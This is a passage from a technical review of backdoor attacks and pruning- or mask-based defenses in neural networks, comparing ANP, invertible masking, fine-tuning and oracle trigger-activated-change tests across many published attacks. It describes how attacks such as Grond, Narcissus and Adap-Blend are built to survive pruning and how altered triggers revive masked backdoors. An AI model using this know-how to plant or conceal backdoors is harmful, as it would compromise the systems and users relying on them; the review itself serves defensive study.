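| Trigger | ASR of pattern recovered from full network (%) | ASR of pattern recovered from ticket (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grey patch | 71.4 | 91.2 |
| Coloured patch | 48.0 | 99.6 |
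| Clean-label | 9.6 | 99.8 |

Someone who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the ASR, so Chen and colleagues needed another way to tell which round had produced the winning ticket. They train each candidate for ten more steps on the poisoned data and compare the network before and after. If φ₁ and φ₂ are the two sets of weights and E is the training error, the score is

max over α of E(αφ₁ + (1 − α)φ₂) − (E(φ₁) + E(φ₂))/2,

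with α between 0 and 1. It measures how far the error rises on a straight line between the two networks, compared with their average. In most tests, the score peaked at the winning ticket, but for clean-label attacks it missed the ticket in three runs out of ten.

The ten extra steps also weakened the backdoor. Those steps changed only the values of the remaining weights, so the values must matter, although Chen and colleagues take the result as a sign that the backdoor lies mostly in the pattern of which weights remain. Random pruning produced no winning ticket, while deleting the smallest weights all at once did.

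### Two measures of a backdoor's size

In one experiment, a backdoor survived the removal of 99% of the weights, but in another, removing 5% of the neurons eliminated it. Chen and colleagues suggest that the earlier work on sensitive neurons confused the effects of pruning with those of fine-tuning on clean data. That can't explain Wu and Wang's results, because their method doesn't use fine-tuning.

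A simpler explanation is that the two methods delete different things. Removing the smallest weights leaves the large ones, and a backdoor may rely on those, as Li, Jiang and Yi's tests on filters suggest. Wu and Wang's search targets the neurons that seem to belong to the backdoor, whatever their location or size.

*Quarantine* concerns how few weights can carry the backdoor, while Wu and Wang's results concern how few neurons need to be deleted to stop it. Suppose a network has 20 separate trigger detectors of three neurons each, any of which can force the target label. Three neurons are enough to carry the backdoor, but removing it takes at least 20 deletions, one from each detector. If the network instead has a single detector that needs all 50 of its neurons, carrying the backdoor takes 50 neurons, but deleting any one of them removes it.

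A winning ticket gives an upper bound on how many weights are needed to carry the backdoor, just as a backdoor-free subnetwork gives an upper bound on how many must be deleted to remove it. But the ticket's bound applies to what the architecture can learn. Chen and colleagues retrained the network on poisoned data after almost every round of deletions, so training could rebuild the backdoor in the remaining weights. In the original network, the same backdoor may have been spread over many more weights. The result does show that detecting a fixed patch takes far fewer weights than distinguishing ten kinds of object, which is why the clean task fails first when training has to fit both into a shrinking network.

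## How far backdoor and clean parameters overlap

Counting deletions shows roughly how many neurons a search removed, but not what those neurons did. Someone who has the attacker's trigger can examine this more directly by measuring how much the trigger changes each neuron's output.

### Measuring the response to the trigger

Zheng and colleagues took this measurement when they checked whether sensitive channels belong to the backdoor. It goes by the name of trigger-activated change, or TAC. Xu and Koffas (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, compute it for neuron k as

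TAC_k = (1/n) · Σᵢ ‖h_k(xᵢ) − h_k(T(xᵢ))‖,

where x₁ to xₙ are clean images, T adds the trigger, h_k is the neuron's output, and the bars stand for length. (A channel has one output for each position in the image, so its change is a list of numbers with a length.) TAC is an oracle measure, because a defender who doesn't have the trigger can't compute it.

*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* uses a signed version, which averages h_k(T(x)) − h_k(x), so increases and decreases can cancel. Suppose the trigger raises a neuron's output from 1 to 4 on half the images and lowers it from 4 to 1 on the rest. The unsigned version gives 3, while the signed version gives zero. Such cancellation may be uncommon with a fixed trigger, which tends to activate similar neurons regardless of the image.

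A high TAC shows that a neuron responds to the trigger, but the response may not matter to the attack. In the last hidden layer, each class score is a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs, so we can calculate how much each neuron contributes. If d_k is the signed change in neuron k, and w_{t,k} and w_{j,k} are its weights in the scores for the target t and another class j, the trigger raises the target's lead over class j by

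Σ_k d_k · (w_{t,k} − w_{j,k}).

A neuron that changes by 5 and whose two weights differ by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the lead, while one that changes by 2 and whose weights differ by 1.5 adds 3. TAC ranks the first neuron higher, although the second adds six times as much to the lead. TAC also doesn't measure whether the clean task depends on a neuron, which has to be tested by deleting it.

### Deleting the neurons that respond most

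Xu and Koffas trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with common backdoor attacks and calculated TAC for the 512 neurons in the layer before the final classification step. The values were much higher than in a clean network, and a few neurons had especially high values. They then deleted the neurons with TAC above various cut-offs and measured clean accuracy and ASR for each cut-off.

Deleting the high-TAC neurons separated the backdoor from the clean task with BadNets, and Xu and Koffas conclude that this can separate the two in the common attacks they compared. They plotted the results against the TAC cut-off rather than the number of neurons deleted, so the experiment supports separability but does not show how many neurons the backdoor occupies. But when they repeated the deletions on their own attack, which was designed to spread the backdoor over many neurons, clean accuracy fell.

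Their tests of practical defenses, which don't use the trigger, mostly support the same conclusion. They ran three methods that only delete neurons (ANP, the sensitivity ranking and Reconstructive Neuron Pruning) against 12 published attacks. In nine of the 12 networks, at least one method brought the ASR below 5% while reducing clean accuracy by less than four points. The table shows the result with the lowest ASR for each of the nine.

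| Attack | Method | Clean accuracy lost (points) | ASR left (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | ANP | 1.53 | 1.06 |
| Blend | ANP | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| WaNet | ANP | 2.52 | 0.49 |
| Input-aware | Reconstructive Neuron Pruning | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| BPP | sensitivity ranking | 0.82 | 1.89 |
| Clean-label | sensitivity ranking | 3.35 | 0.38 |
| SSDT | ANP | −0.18 (a gain) | 0.60 |
| DFST | sensitivity ranking | 2.80 | 3.53 |
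| DFBA | Reconstructive Neuron Pruning | 0.03 | 0.90 |

DFBA is a useful check because the backdoor's location is known. The attacker writes the backdoor directly into a trained network as a path of one neuron in each layer except the output layer. Reconstructive Neuron Pruning removed it with almost no loss of clean accuracy, while the other two methods each left an attack success rate of nearly 10%.

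None of the three methods met the same standard for AdvDoor, Narcissus or Adap-Blend. Xu and Koffas found signs that these backdoors are harder to distinguish from the clean task even inside the network. They took the outputs of the last hidden layer, g(x), and used clean images to learn a soft mask m that minimises

L(g(x) ⊙ m) − L(g(x) ⊙ (1 − m)) + λ · |m|,

where L is the classification error and |m| is the sum of the mask's entries. The mask should keep the features that identify an image correctly and leave the misleading ones in its complement. If the complement contained nothing informative, the classifier would be guessing among ten classes, with an error of about ln 10, or 2.3. A much higher error means that some features actively push clean images towards wrong labels, as a backdoor's features might.

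In the WaNet, input-aware and BPP networks, the complement had a much higher error than the masked features. The gap was smaller for AdvDoor, Narcissus and Adap-Blend, the three attacks that the pruning methods had failed to remove. The test covers only one layer, and the search deliberately raises the complement's error, so a high error in a single network would prove little. But the differences between attacks suggest that the amount of overlap varies from attack to attack.

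Fine-tuning provides some further evidence. After FT-SAM repaired networks backdoored by ten of the common attacks, a few neurons in the last group of layers had changed far more than the others. This may reflect FT-SAM's tendency to shrink unusually large weights, although it has no mask and can spread its changes across every neuron.

### Overlap without entanglement

Deleting a backdoor can still be possible when it shares most of its neurons with the clean task. For example, if a backdoor needs all 100 of its neurons to work and the clean task needs only 95 of them, deleting any one of the other five disables the backdoor without reducing clean accuracy.

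A backdoor can also share few neurons with the clean task and still be impossible to mask out without harming that task. Suppose a backdoor has two trigger detectors, either of which can force the target label. One has 90 neurons of its own, and the other consists of ten neurons that the clean task needs. Only a tenth of the backdoor's neurons are shared, but masking the 90 leaves the second detector working, and masking the ten harms the clean task. To remove a backdoor without this harm, a mask must break every route from the trigger to the target label at a point the clean task doesn't use.

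This distinction helps in interpreting *Backdoor Attacks on Federated Learning with Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2021), which seems to show a large overlap. The paper studies federated learning, in which many devices train a shared network on their own data and send only parameters to a central server. In a version called LotteryFL, each device prunes its network to a lottery ticket to save computing power and bandwidth.

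Yin and colleagues trained pairs of networks from the same random starting point, one on clean data and the other on data that included poisoned images. They pruned 30%, 50% or 70% of the channels in each and compared the two masks. Channels kept in the clean network were likely to be kept in the backdoored one too, and the researchers suggest that these shared channels include "key neurons" that are decisive for clean accuracy.

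The masks were between 58% and 80% similar, but some similarity would arise by chance. If two unrelated masks each remove a fraction p of the channels, they agree on a channel with probability p² + (1 − p)². That is 58% when p is 0.3 or 0.7, and 50% when p is 0.5. A more informative figure is the share of the clean ticket's channels that the backdoored ticket also keeps. If k = 1 − p is the fraction each mask keeps and s is the fraction of matching entries, this share is

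(s − 1 + 2k) / 2k.

The table applies the formula to the results for a white-square trigger, assuming that the published similarity is the fraction of matching entries and that each mask removes exactly the stated fraction of channels.

| Network and dataset | 30% pruned | 50% pruned | 70% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected by chance | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 76% | 71% | 62% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 76% | 76% | 57% |
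| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 77% | 59% | 30% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 85% | 78% | 59% |

In most cases, the backdoored ticket kept many more of the same channels than expected by chance. But for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the combination many of the pruning studies use, the overlap was no greater than chance when 70% of the channels were pruned.

However, these figures compare a backdoored network with a clean one, and don't measure how far the backdoor and clean tasks overlap within one network. The backdoored network also has to classify clean images, so we would expect it to keep many of the same channels wherever its backdoor is. Those shared channels might play no part in the backdoor.

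The comparison also lacks a good control. With fixed random seeds and identical data, two clean tickets were 100% alike, but almost any change to the training data could have lowered that figure. A further experiment partly addresses this problem. The researchers split CIFAR-10 into ten parts, poisoned three, and trained a network on each of the ten. Although every network had different data, the poisoned tickets were visibly less similar to the clean ones than the clean ones were to each other. Poisoning therefore seems to change which channels pruning keeps.

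The two tasks may also compete for channels. After retraining on clean data, the backdoored VGG-16 was 2.1 points less accurate than the clean one on CIFAR-100 without pruning, and 6.9 points less accurate with 70% of the channels removed. The gap could have widened because the backdoor used channels of its own, leaving fewer for the clean task. But poisoned data might instead have led to a worse choice of channels, and the gap did not widen in this way for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10.

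The invertible masks of Dunnett and colleagues leave most channels in a backbone that the clean and backdoor tasks share. Across their tests, the search selected between 0.16% and 13.03% of the channels for masking.

That does not measure how much the two tasks overlap, because the backbone also contains idle channels and channels that serve only one task but that neither mask had to remove. As noted in the section on definitions, the method needs a backbone because its inverse mask must also leave a connected network.

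The results contain some indirect evidence of overlap. On Tiny ImageNet, networks in which the search selected more channels generally lost more clean accuracy. The rank correlation was between 0.58 and 0.93, depending on the architecture, where 1 means the two always rise together. The traffic-sign data showed the same tendency in three of four architectures. On CIFAR-10, the relationship was weak or negative. A network may have fewer unneeded channels when it has to distinguish 200 classes instead of ten, so mistakes in the selection would reduce clean accuracy more.

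### Separable as a direction

A backdoor can be cleanly separate from the ordinary task and still have no neurons of its own. The network below, which we can call Network 4, uses the same images and trigger as the three small networks in the section on definitions:

h1 = ReLU(x + t), h2 = ReLU(1 + x − t)

A = 0.5·h1 + 0.5·h2 − 0.5, B = 1.5 + h1 − h2

As before, x is 1 for class A and 0 for class B, t is 1 if the trigger is present, and B is the attacker's target. Working through the sums gives A = x and B = 0.5 + 2t, exactly the scores of Network 1. In Network 1, deleting one neuron removed the backdoor. Here, no choice of neurons works. (A deleted neuron keeps its bias, so h2 still outputs 1.)

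| Deleted | Clean accuracy (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 100 | 100 |
| h1 | 100 | 100 |
| h2 | 50 | 100 |
| both | 50 | 100 |

TAC doesn't help either, because the trigger changes both neurons by the same amount, raising h1 by 1 and lowering h2 by 1 on every image. The two tasks share both neurons but use separate directions. The class of the image affects only the sum, h1 + h2 = 1 + 2x, and the trigger affects only the difference, h1 − h2 = 2t − 1. Holding the difference at its clean value of −1 therefore gives the rest of the network the same input for a triggered image as for its clean version.

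We can also remove this backdoor by moving the weights in one direction. The weights and bias in B's score are 1, −1 and 1.5, and a clean version would have 0, 0 and 0.5. The difference between them, τ = (1, −1, 1), is a direction in weight space, the space in which each parameter is one coordinate. Subtracting a fraction α of τ gives

B = 0.5 + 2(1 − α)t.

The triggered class A image has an A score of 1, so the network classifies it correctly when α is above 0.75. At α = 1, the trigger has no effect.

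Applying a mask is a restricted form of the same operation. Since m ⊙ θ = θ − (1 − m) ⊙ θ, it also subtracts a list of numbers from the parameters, but it can only set each parameter to zero or leave it unchanged. Subtracting a general direction can shrink, enlarge or reverse the sign of each parameter. Masking individual weights allows more changes than masking neurons, and one weight mask does cure Network 4, by cutting the connection from h1 to B.

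In a large network, removing a direction is less exact. If ∇f(x; θ) lists how quickly a class score changes as each parameter changes, then for small steps

f(x; θ − ατ) ≈ f(x; θ) − α · τ · ∇f(x; θ).

A useful direction τ would make the product τ · ∇f close to zero for clean images but large for triggered ones. Moving the weights along τ would then weaken the backdoor with little effect on the clean task. In this sense the two would be orthogonal in weight space, which could be true even if τ changes every neuron in the network. This first-order approximation gets worse as the steps get larger, so the repaired network would still need testing.

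*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* applies the idea to the outputs of the last hidden layer. The method assumes that the trigger's effect there is small but just enough to produce the target label. For each class k, it finds the shortest list of numbers s that would move all the available clean images into that class:

minimise ½‖s‖² subject to (w_k − w_j) · (x̂ᵢ + s) ≥ 0 for every other class j and every image i.

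Here x̂ᵢ is the layer's output for image i, and w_k and w_j hold the class weights. The formula omits the biases. For each rival class, only the image that is hardest to move matters, so CIFAR-10 requires nine conditions, however many images the defender has. A solution exists whenever the layer has more neurons than there are conditions and no condition is a combination of the others. Clean networks therefore have such directions too. The method identifies the target class as the one whose direction is unusually short compared with those for the other classes.

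In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the direction found for the target class correlated strongly with the true TAC, even though the search used only clean images. This suggests that a single direction captures much of the trigger's effect in the last layer.

The solution is a weighted sum of the differences w_k − w_j, so this direction will usually involve nearly all the neurons in the layer. Pruning deletes only some of these neurons, so it captures only part of the direction. That may be why pruning with this estimate left a high ASR for the Trojan attack, as noted in the section on learned masks. Fine-tuning can use the whole direction. The method adds it to the outputs for clean images and trains the network to keep giving those images their original labels.

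### Whether triggered images recover

If a mask has removed a backdoor completely, adding the trigger should make little difference to the network's answers. The ASR alone can't show this, so Dunnett and colleagues also report the recovery difference ratio, or RDR:

RDR = 1 − (accuracy on triggered images after the repair) / (clean accuracy before the repair).

If a network has a clean accuracy of 94% and its masked version correctly labels 74% of triggered images, the RDR is 1 − 0.74/0.94, or about 21%. A lower RDR is better.

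In their 2025 comparison, with 100 clean images per class, the median RDR was 21.2% for invertible masking and 56.9% for ANP. For a network that began at 94%, an RDR of 56.9% means that only about 41% of triggered images get their correct labels. With ANP's median ASR of 16.7%, some 43% of triggered images would escape the target label but still get a wrong one. (This is only a rough illustration, since the two medians may come from different networks.)

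The table adds two methods that use fine-tuning alone, FT-SAM and SAU.

| Method | Median ASR, 100 images per class (%) | Median RDR, 2 images (%) | Median RDR, 10 images (%) | Median RDR, 100 images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANP | 16.7 | 65.8 | 58.5 | 56.9 |
| Adversarial Weight Masking | 66.5 | 87.2 | 86.6 | 82.1 |
| Reconstructive Neuron Pruning | 80.6 | 90.2 | 93.3 | 89.6 |
| Invertible masking | 4.2 | 38.9 | 28.5 | 21.2 |
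| *Fine-Pruning* | 12.4 | 66.5 | 56.1 | 36.7 |
| FT-SAM | 3.3 | 55.3 | 33.7 | 15.5 |
| SAU | 2.3 | 57.7 | 42.1 | 37.1 |

Extra images helped ANP suppress the target label much more than they helped it restore the correct one. As the number of images per class rose from two to 100, ANP's median ASR fell by 34.7 points, but its median RDR fell by only 8.9. SAU had the lowest ASR in the table, but its RDR was higher than *Fine-Pruning*'s.

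This can happen if the trigger affects several class scores. Suppose a clean picture of a ship scores 5 for "ship", 2 for "frog" and 1 for "aeroplane", and the trigger adds 8 to the "aeroplane" score and subtracts 4 from the "ship" score. A mask that removes only the first effect leaves scores of 1, 2 and 1, so the network answers "frog". The ASR for this image is zero, but the trigger still lowers the "ship" score enough to cause a wrong answer.

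Poor recovery can also have more ordinary causes. A masked network may have become less accurate on all images, with or without a trigger. To separate this from the trigger's own effect, we can subtract the relative loss of clean accuracy from the RDR:

RDR − accuracy loss = (clean accuracy after the repair − triggered accuracy after the repair) / (clean accuracy before the repair).

Dunnett and colleagues give results for individual attacks on a ResNet-18 trained on traffic signs, repaired by invertible masking with ten clean images per class. All figures are percentages, and the last column is the difference just described. SSBA uses a second network to create a different, nearly invisible trigger for each image.

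| Attack | ASR | Accuracy loss | RDR | Effect of the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.1 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 0.1 |
| Input-aware | 1.1 | 4.7 | 7.1 | 2.4 |
| BPP | 0.0 | 1.4 | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| SSBA | 1.0 | 4.0 | 26.0 | 22.0 |

(WaNet is missing because the paper's appendices give ASRs of both 1.7% and 17.2% for what appears to be the same test.)

After masking, the BadNets trigger hardly affected accuracy, so almost all the remaining errors came from the deletions. The SSBA network also had a very low ASR, but its trigger still caused many errors. Some of these may not come from the backdoor, since a trigger that covers or distorts part of a picture can cause errors in a clean network too. Testing the same triggers on a clean network would show how much recovery is possible.

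### Reviving a masked backdoor

An attacker may also be able to change the trigger after the defender has repaired the network. In a method Zhu, Liang and Wu presented in 2024, the attacker queries the repaired network with triggered images as often as necessary and sees the probability it assigns to each class. The attacker uses these probabilities to find a further small change to each image that brings back the target label. If these changes work because part of the original backdoor remains, a low ASR on the original trigger makes the network look safer than it is.

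Dunnett and colleagues tried this method on traffic-sign networks repaired by invertible masking, FT-SAM and SAU, with 100 clean images per class. The table shows the ASR with the altered triggers.

| Attack | Architecture | Invertible masking (%) | FT-SAM (%) | SAU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | ResNet | 61.39 | 58.45 | 0.41 |
| BadNets | MobileNet | 78.18 | 58.01 | 44.07 |
| BPP | ResNet | 19.06 | 43.75 | 41.64 |
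| BPP | MobileNet | 28.34 | 44.14 | 26.53 |
| Input-aware | ResNet | 44.15 | 73.90 | 22.81 |
| Input-aware | MobileNet | 37.86 | 51.04 | 22.90 |
| SSBA | ResNet | 98.19 | 84.34 | 70.68 |
| SSBA | MobileNet | 94.42 | 94.47 | 67.27 |
| WaNet | ResNet | 91.59 | 49.86 | 63.94 |
| WaNet | MobileNet | 51.03 | 52.83 | 43.16 |

The median ASR of the masked MobileNets was only 0.5% with the original BadNets trigger but 78.18% with the altered one. Over all ten cases, the average ASR was about 60% for invertible masking, almost the same as for FT-SAM, and about 40% for SAU. Dunnett and colleagues say that the ASR of their method stayed below 50% in half the cases, but by their figures it did so in only four of the ten.

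SAU's ASRs were lower, but its RDR, averaged over the ten cases, was only about two points better than invertible masking's. Evidently, many of the altered images that did not get the target label got another wrong label instead.

It is unclear how much of this is the old backdoor coming back, because the comparison includes no clean network. Some of the successes could be ordinary adversarial examples, which also fool networks trained without a backdoor. A useful control would apply the same search to a clean network, with the same target label and the same limit on changes to the image.

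Leftover backdoor parameters are still a plausible part of the explanation. Invertible masks can leave a channel at reduced strength, and a stronger trigger can make up for the reduction, as it did with the soft mask on Network 2. A hard mask prevents this only if it cuts every route from the trigger to the target label. In Network 1, deleting h2 cuts the only route, so no change to t can bring the backdoor back. But deletions can also leave enough of a backdoor to be revived, as in the pruned BadNets network whose ASR returned to 100% after fine-tuning.

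## Backdoors that no tested mask removes

Some backdoors resist every mask tested, unlike those that a mask suppresses but an altered trigger can revive. The attack success rate (ASR) either stays high or falls only when clean accuracy falls too. The backdoor may rely on parameters the clean task also needs, so that no good mask exists, or the search may have missed a good mask.

The failed searches were too weak if any mask can remove the backdoor with little loss of clean accuracy. If an oracle mask, chosen using the true trigger, also damages the clean task, it becomes more likely that the backdoor and the clean task rely on some of the same parts of the network.

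### Triggers that resemble ordinary features

In tests by Xu and Koffas on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, three of the 12 published attacks resisted every pruning method. All three had an ASR above 99% before pruning. The table shows the ASR after each method, with the loss of clean accuracy in brackets. *Fine-Pruning* includes fine-tuning here, while the other three methods only delete neurons.

| Attack | *Fine-Pruning*: ASR, % (points lost) | ANP: ASR, % (points lost) | Sensitivity ranking: ASR, % (points lost) | Reconstructive Neuron Pruning: ASR, % (points lost) |
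|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDoor | 98.69 (0.60) | 28.83 (2.51) | 6.13 (4.75) | 44.60 (3.80) |
| Narcissus | 96.54 (0.09) | 49.18 (3.82) | 97.82 (0.39) | 94.59 (2.48) |
| Adap-Blend | 95.50 (0.68) | 67.73 (6.26) | 99.62 (0.25) | 1.56 (14.11) |

AdvDoor barely counts as a failure. The sensitivity ranking would have removed it under a slightly looser standard, such as an ASR of at most 7% and a loss of at most five points.

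The Narcissus trigger contains features typical of the target class. A network must already respond to these features to recognise clean images of that class, so it may need few parameters used only for the trigger. In Network 3 from the section on definitions, an extreme case, the trigger and the class feature arrive as a single number, so no deletion can separate them.

The sensitivity ranking also failed against Narcissus on two other datasets, leaving an ASR of 97.60% on traffic signs and 86.37% on a 200-class subset of ImageNet. Fine-tuning did better on CIFAR-10, but the best of five methods still left 23.98%. Fine-tuning doesn't have to pick out the backdoor's neurons, so a poor choice of neurons can't be the whole reason this backdoor is hard to remove. Overlap is a plausible explanation, although none of these tests measures it directly.

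Adap-Blend overlays a faint picture, as Blend does, but is designed to make the network's internal responses to triggered and clean images hard to tell apart. Reconstructive Neuron Pruning reduced its ASR to 1.56%, but clean accuracy fell by 14 points, from 92.74% to 78.63%. This is worse than simply never predicting the target class, which would reduce ASR to zero and lower accuracy by at most ten points, since one test image in ten belongs to that class.

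The large loss might suggest that the backdoor and the clean task share essential neurons. But in the same set of tests, Reconstructive Neuron Pruning also cost a BadNets network 9.09 points and left an ASR of 13.82%, while ANP removed that backdoor with a loss of only 1.53 points. A large loss under this method can therefore mean that it chose the wrong filters. A fine-tuning method called FST reduced Adap-Blend's ASR to 1.19% and lost just 1.83 points, so repairing the network doesn't have to be costly. (Fine-tuning can reach weights that no mask can, so this doesn't prove that a good mask exists.)

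In Xu and Koffas's oracle test from the previous section, deleting the neurons with the highest trigger-activated change removed all ten backdoors tested, with little loss of clean accuracy. The test left out only two of the 12 attacks, so it must have included at least one of AdvDoor, Narcissus and Adap-Blend. A good mask therefore exists for at least one of these three, but the practical searches were too weak to find it.

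### Clean-label poisoning of spiking networks

In *Temporal Poisoning*, Riaño, Picek and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors in spiking networks, whose neurons build up charge over time and send a brief pulse when it passes a threshold. The networks classified recordings from event cameras, which report when each pixel becomes brighter or darker. The trigger changed only the timing of these events, and the poisoned recordings kept their correct labels.

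The researchers tested two architectures on three datasets, running each combination three times. They applied only the pruning stage of *Fine-Pruning* to the last spiking layer before the classifier. They used 2,000 clean recordings and allowed accuracy to fall by at most four points.

The attack success rate did not change in three of the six combinations. In the other three, it fell by an average of 12, 25 and 28 points, with standard errors of 11, 14 and 27 points. The results varied so much between runs that even the larger declines may be due to chance.

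Neither clean-label nor ordinary poisoning changes the weights directly, and in both cases training determines which neurons respond to the trigger. This weakens Riaño and colleagues' argument that clean-label poisoning, because it never changes the weights directly, forces the network to learn the trigger with neurons that already serve the clean task. Masks have also removed clean-label backdoors from image networks, including Turner and colleagues' backdoor in Xu and Koffas's tests.

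Another experiment by Riaño and colleagues suggests that the pruned layer did respond distinctively to the trigger. They used Spectral Signatures, a method that finds the direction in which a layer's activity varies most among examples of one class and flags the examples furthest along it. In a convolutional network trained on recordings of handwritten digits, the method detected every poisoned example of the strongest attack, with a false alarm rate of 1%. Yet deleting the least active neurons from the same layer of this type of network did not change the ASR.

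The trigger's effect on that layer may be a direction spread over many neurons, as in Network 4 from the previous section, or it may involve neurons that are also active on clean recordings. Ranking neurons by activity would miss the effect in either case. Riaño and colleagues tried only this ranking, in one late layer, and did not test a learned or oracle mask, so their result is much better evidence of a weak search than of overlap.

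### Networks that nobody poisoned

Networks trained on clean data can also respond to a fixed pattern as if it were a trigger. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) calls this a natural backdoor and reports 315 of them in 56 normally trained networks from the internet, with at least one in every network.

A patch covering 0.9% of the picture made one image classifier assign 93.82% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images to a single class. The planted patch used for comparison covered 4.6%. In a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, adding the word "tomatoes" could reverse the classification of 90% of the test reviews.

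Natural backdoors use a single pattern or transformation that works on many inputs, unlike adversarial examples tailored to one picture. Tao and colleagues attribute them mainly to the composition of the training data, with some influence from the architecture and the training procedure. If a pattern is strongly associated with one class in clean data, the network may learn it as ordinary evidence for that class, leaving no separate trigger detector to delete.

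Tao and colleagues report that defenses designed for planted backdoors are largely ineffective against natural ones. Existing scanners found at most 65 of the 315. Retraining the networks specifically against natural backdoors removed them and reduced accuracy by less than 2%, so ordinary accuracy evidently depends little on them. But retraining also changes the weights that pruning would keep, so its success doesn't show that pruning alone would work.

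Natural backdoors plausibly share neurons with clean behaviour, since ordinary training produced both, but a general failure of defenses is weak evidence that they do. A direct test would be to delete the neurons through which a known natural trigger acts and see whether clean accuracy falls.

A mask that removes a planted backdoor may leave natural ones in place. The definition of a backdoor-free subnetwork used here is based on the ASR with the attacker's trigger, so a subnetwork that meets it may still respond to other patterns.

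### Backdoors trained to survive pruning

Attackers who control training can prepare for a pruning defense. The 2018 defense paper *Fine-Pruning* also presents such an attack. A year later, Tan and Shokri proposed an attack that trains the network so that its internal responses to triggered inputs look much like those to clean ones. Xu and Koffas note that later attackers also focused on hiding the trigger in the input or in the network's internal responses, and rarely tested their attacks against defenses that examine the parameters.

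Xu and Koffas's own attack, Grond, targets those defenses. Its training repeatedly weakens the neurons that a pruning method would probably single out, so the backdoor relies on many neurons instead of a few conspicuous ones. The table gives the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different shares of poisoned training data, in the same format as before. A negative loss is a gain in accuracy.

| Poisoned data | ASR before (%) | *Fine-Pruning*: ASR, % (points lost) | ANP: ASR, % (points lost) | Sensitivity ranking: ASR, % (points lost) | Reconstructive Neuron Pruning: ASR, % (points lost) |
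|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98.04 | 99.73 (0.34) | 94.01 (2.00) | 87.89 (0.14) | 85.22 (1.60) |
| 1% | 93.51 | 96.32 (0.95) | 91.48 (1.32) | 87.56 (−0.07) | 94.87 (2.13) |
| 0.5% | 92.91 | 90.96 (1.04) | 84.04 (0.49) | 86.82 (−0.16) | 84.63 (2.37) |

None of the methods lowered clean accuracy by more than 2.4 points, so damage to the clean task doesn't explain their failure. They removed little that mattered to either the clean task or the backdoor, as one would also expect from a weak search.

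ANP's failure may have a simple explanation. It relies on backdoored networks being more easily disturbed than clean ones. Xu and Koffas added noise to the normalisation layers of both kinds of network and found no such difference. At a noise level of 0.4, a clean network's accuracy fell from 94.76% to 85.65%, while the Grond network's fell from 94.16% to 88.33%. (This noise was apparently random, whereas ANP looks for the most damaging disturbance, so the comparison is only suggestive.)

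The oracle test is more informative. Xu and Koffas applied to Grond the kind of deletion that had removed the ten earlier backdoors, and it lowered clean accuracy. Ignorance of the trigger can't explain this result, so it does point to overlap. Grond also survived all five fine-tuning methods, which left ASRs between 80.07% and 99.92% with 5% poisoned data.

The overlap may still be limited to the tested units. The deletions covered only whole neurons in the last group of layers, and the neurons that respond most to a trigger aren't always the ones that matter most to the attack. The trigger's signal might have to pass through a few neurons in an earlier layer. A weight mask might also succeed where a neuron mask fails, as it does in Network 2.

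Separability seems to depend partly on training, even when the trigger stays the same. Xu and Koffas combined Grond's training procedure with several earlier attacks and repaired the resulting networks with ANP. The ASR after repair was higher than with ordinary training, especially for BadNets, Blend, AdvDoor, Narcissus and Adap-Blend, but only slightly higher for WaNet, the input-aware attack and BPP. Xu and Koffas suggest that such faint triggers need a few strongly responding neurons to work.

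They also tried to make Grond's trigger survive pruning by changing only the poisoned data. In the version with the highest initial ASR, pruning by the sensitivity ranking reduced the ASR from 90.78% to 5.84% and clean accuracy by 1.32 points. An attacker who can only contribute data may therefore find it harder to make a backdoor that survives pruning.

### Architectures where the search fails

Xu and Koffas also put Grond's trigger into an InceptionNeXt network, a recent convolutional design with large filters, and tried to repair it using the sensitivity ranking. The ASR was still 96.87% with Grond's special training procedure and 96.57% without it, so something other than that training must have made the repair fail on this network.

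The sensitivity ranking also failed against several older attacks on a larger InceptionNeXt network. The table shows the ASR it left in three settings. The SSDT attack works only on images from certain classes.

| Attack | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 (%) | ResNet-18, traffic signs (%) | InceptionNeXt, ImageNet subset (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 49.02 | 0.47 | 64.86 |
| Blend | 0.54 | 0.00 | 23.38 |
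| WaNet | 2.12 | 18.14 | 99.78 |
| Input-aware | 0.74 | 14.63 | 84.49 |
| BPP | 1.89 | 2.29 | 2.34 |
| SSDT | 1.20 | 19.31 | 94.00 |

Changing the dataset while keeping ResNet-18 raised some ASRs, but the highest ASRs were on InceptionNeXt. That network also handled larger images and 200 classes, so the architecture isn't the only possible cause.

This looks like a weak search. Xu and Koffas used the default settings, although Zheng and colleagues, who designed the sensitivity ranking, found that the best cut-off varied between architectures. Xu and Koffas also tested no other pruning method on the ImageNet subset. On that subset, FT-SAM, which only fine-tunes, reduced WaNet's ASR to 0.66% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.83 points. This result gives little reason to think that the clean task depends on the backdoor, though it doesn't prove that a good mask exists.

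Dunnett and colleagues had a similar problem when they applied invertible masking to a vision transformer. A vision transformer cuts a picture into small squares and represents each square by a list of numbers, called an embedding. A stack of blocks then updates these lists. Dunnett and colleagues masked individual positions in the lists because they thought some positions might carry the backdoor.

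The tests used transformers trained to recognise traffic signs, with 10% of the training data poisoned. The masks worked well against BadNets and BPP. The table shows the median results for the input-aware attack. RDR is the recovery difference ratio from the previous section, and it is zero if the repaired network classifies triggered images as accurately as it classified clean images before the repair.

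| Clean images per class | ASR (%) | RDR (%) | Accuracy loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67.4 | 67.8 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 73.4 | 73.5 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 67.3 | 67.4 | 1.9 |

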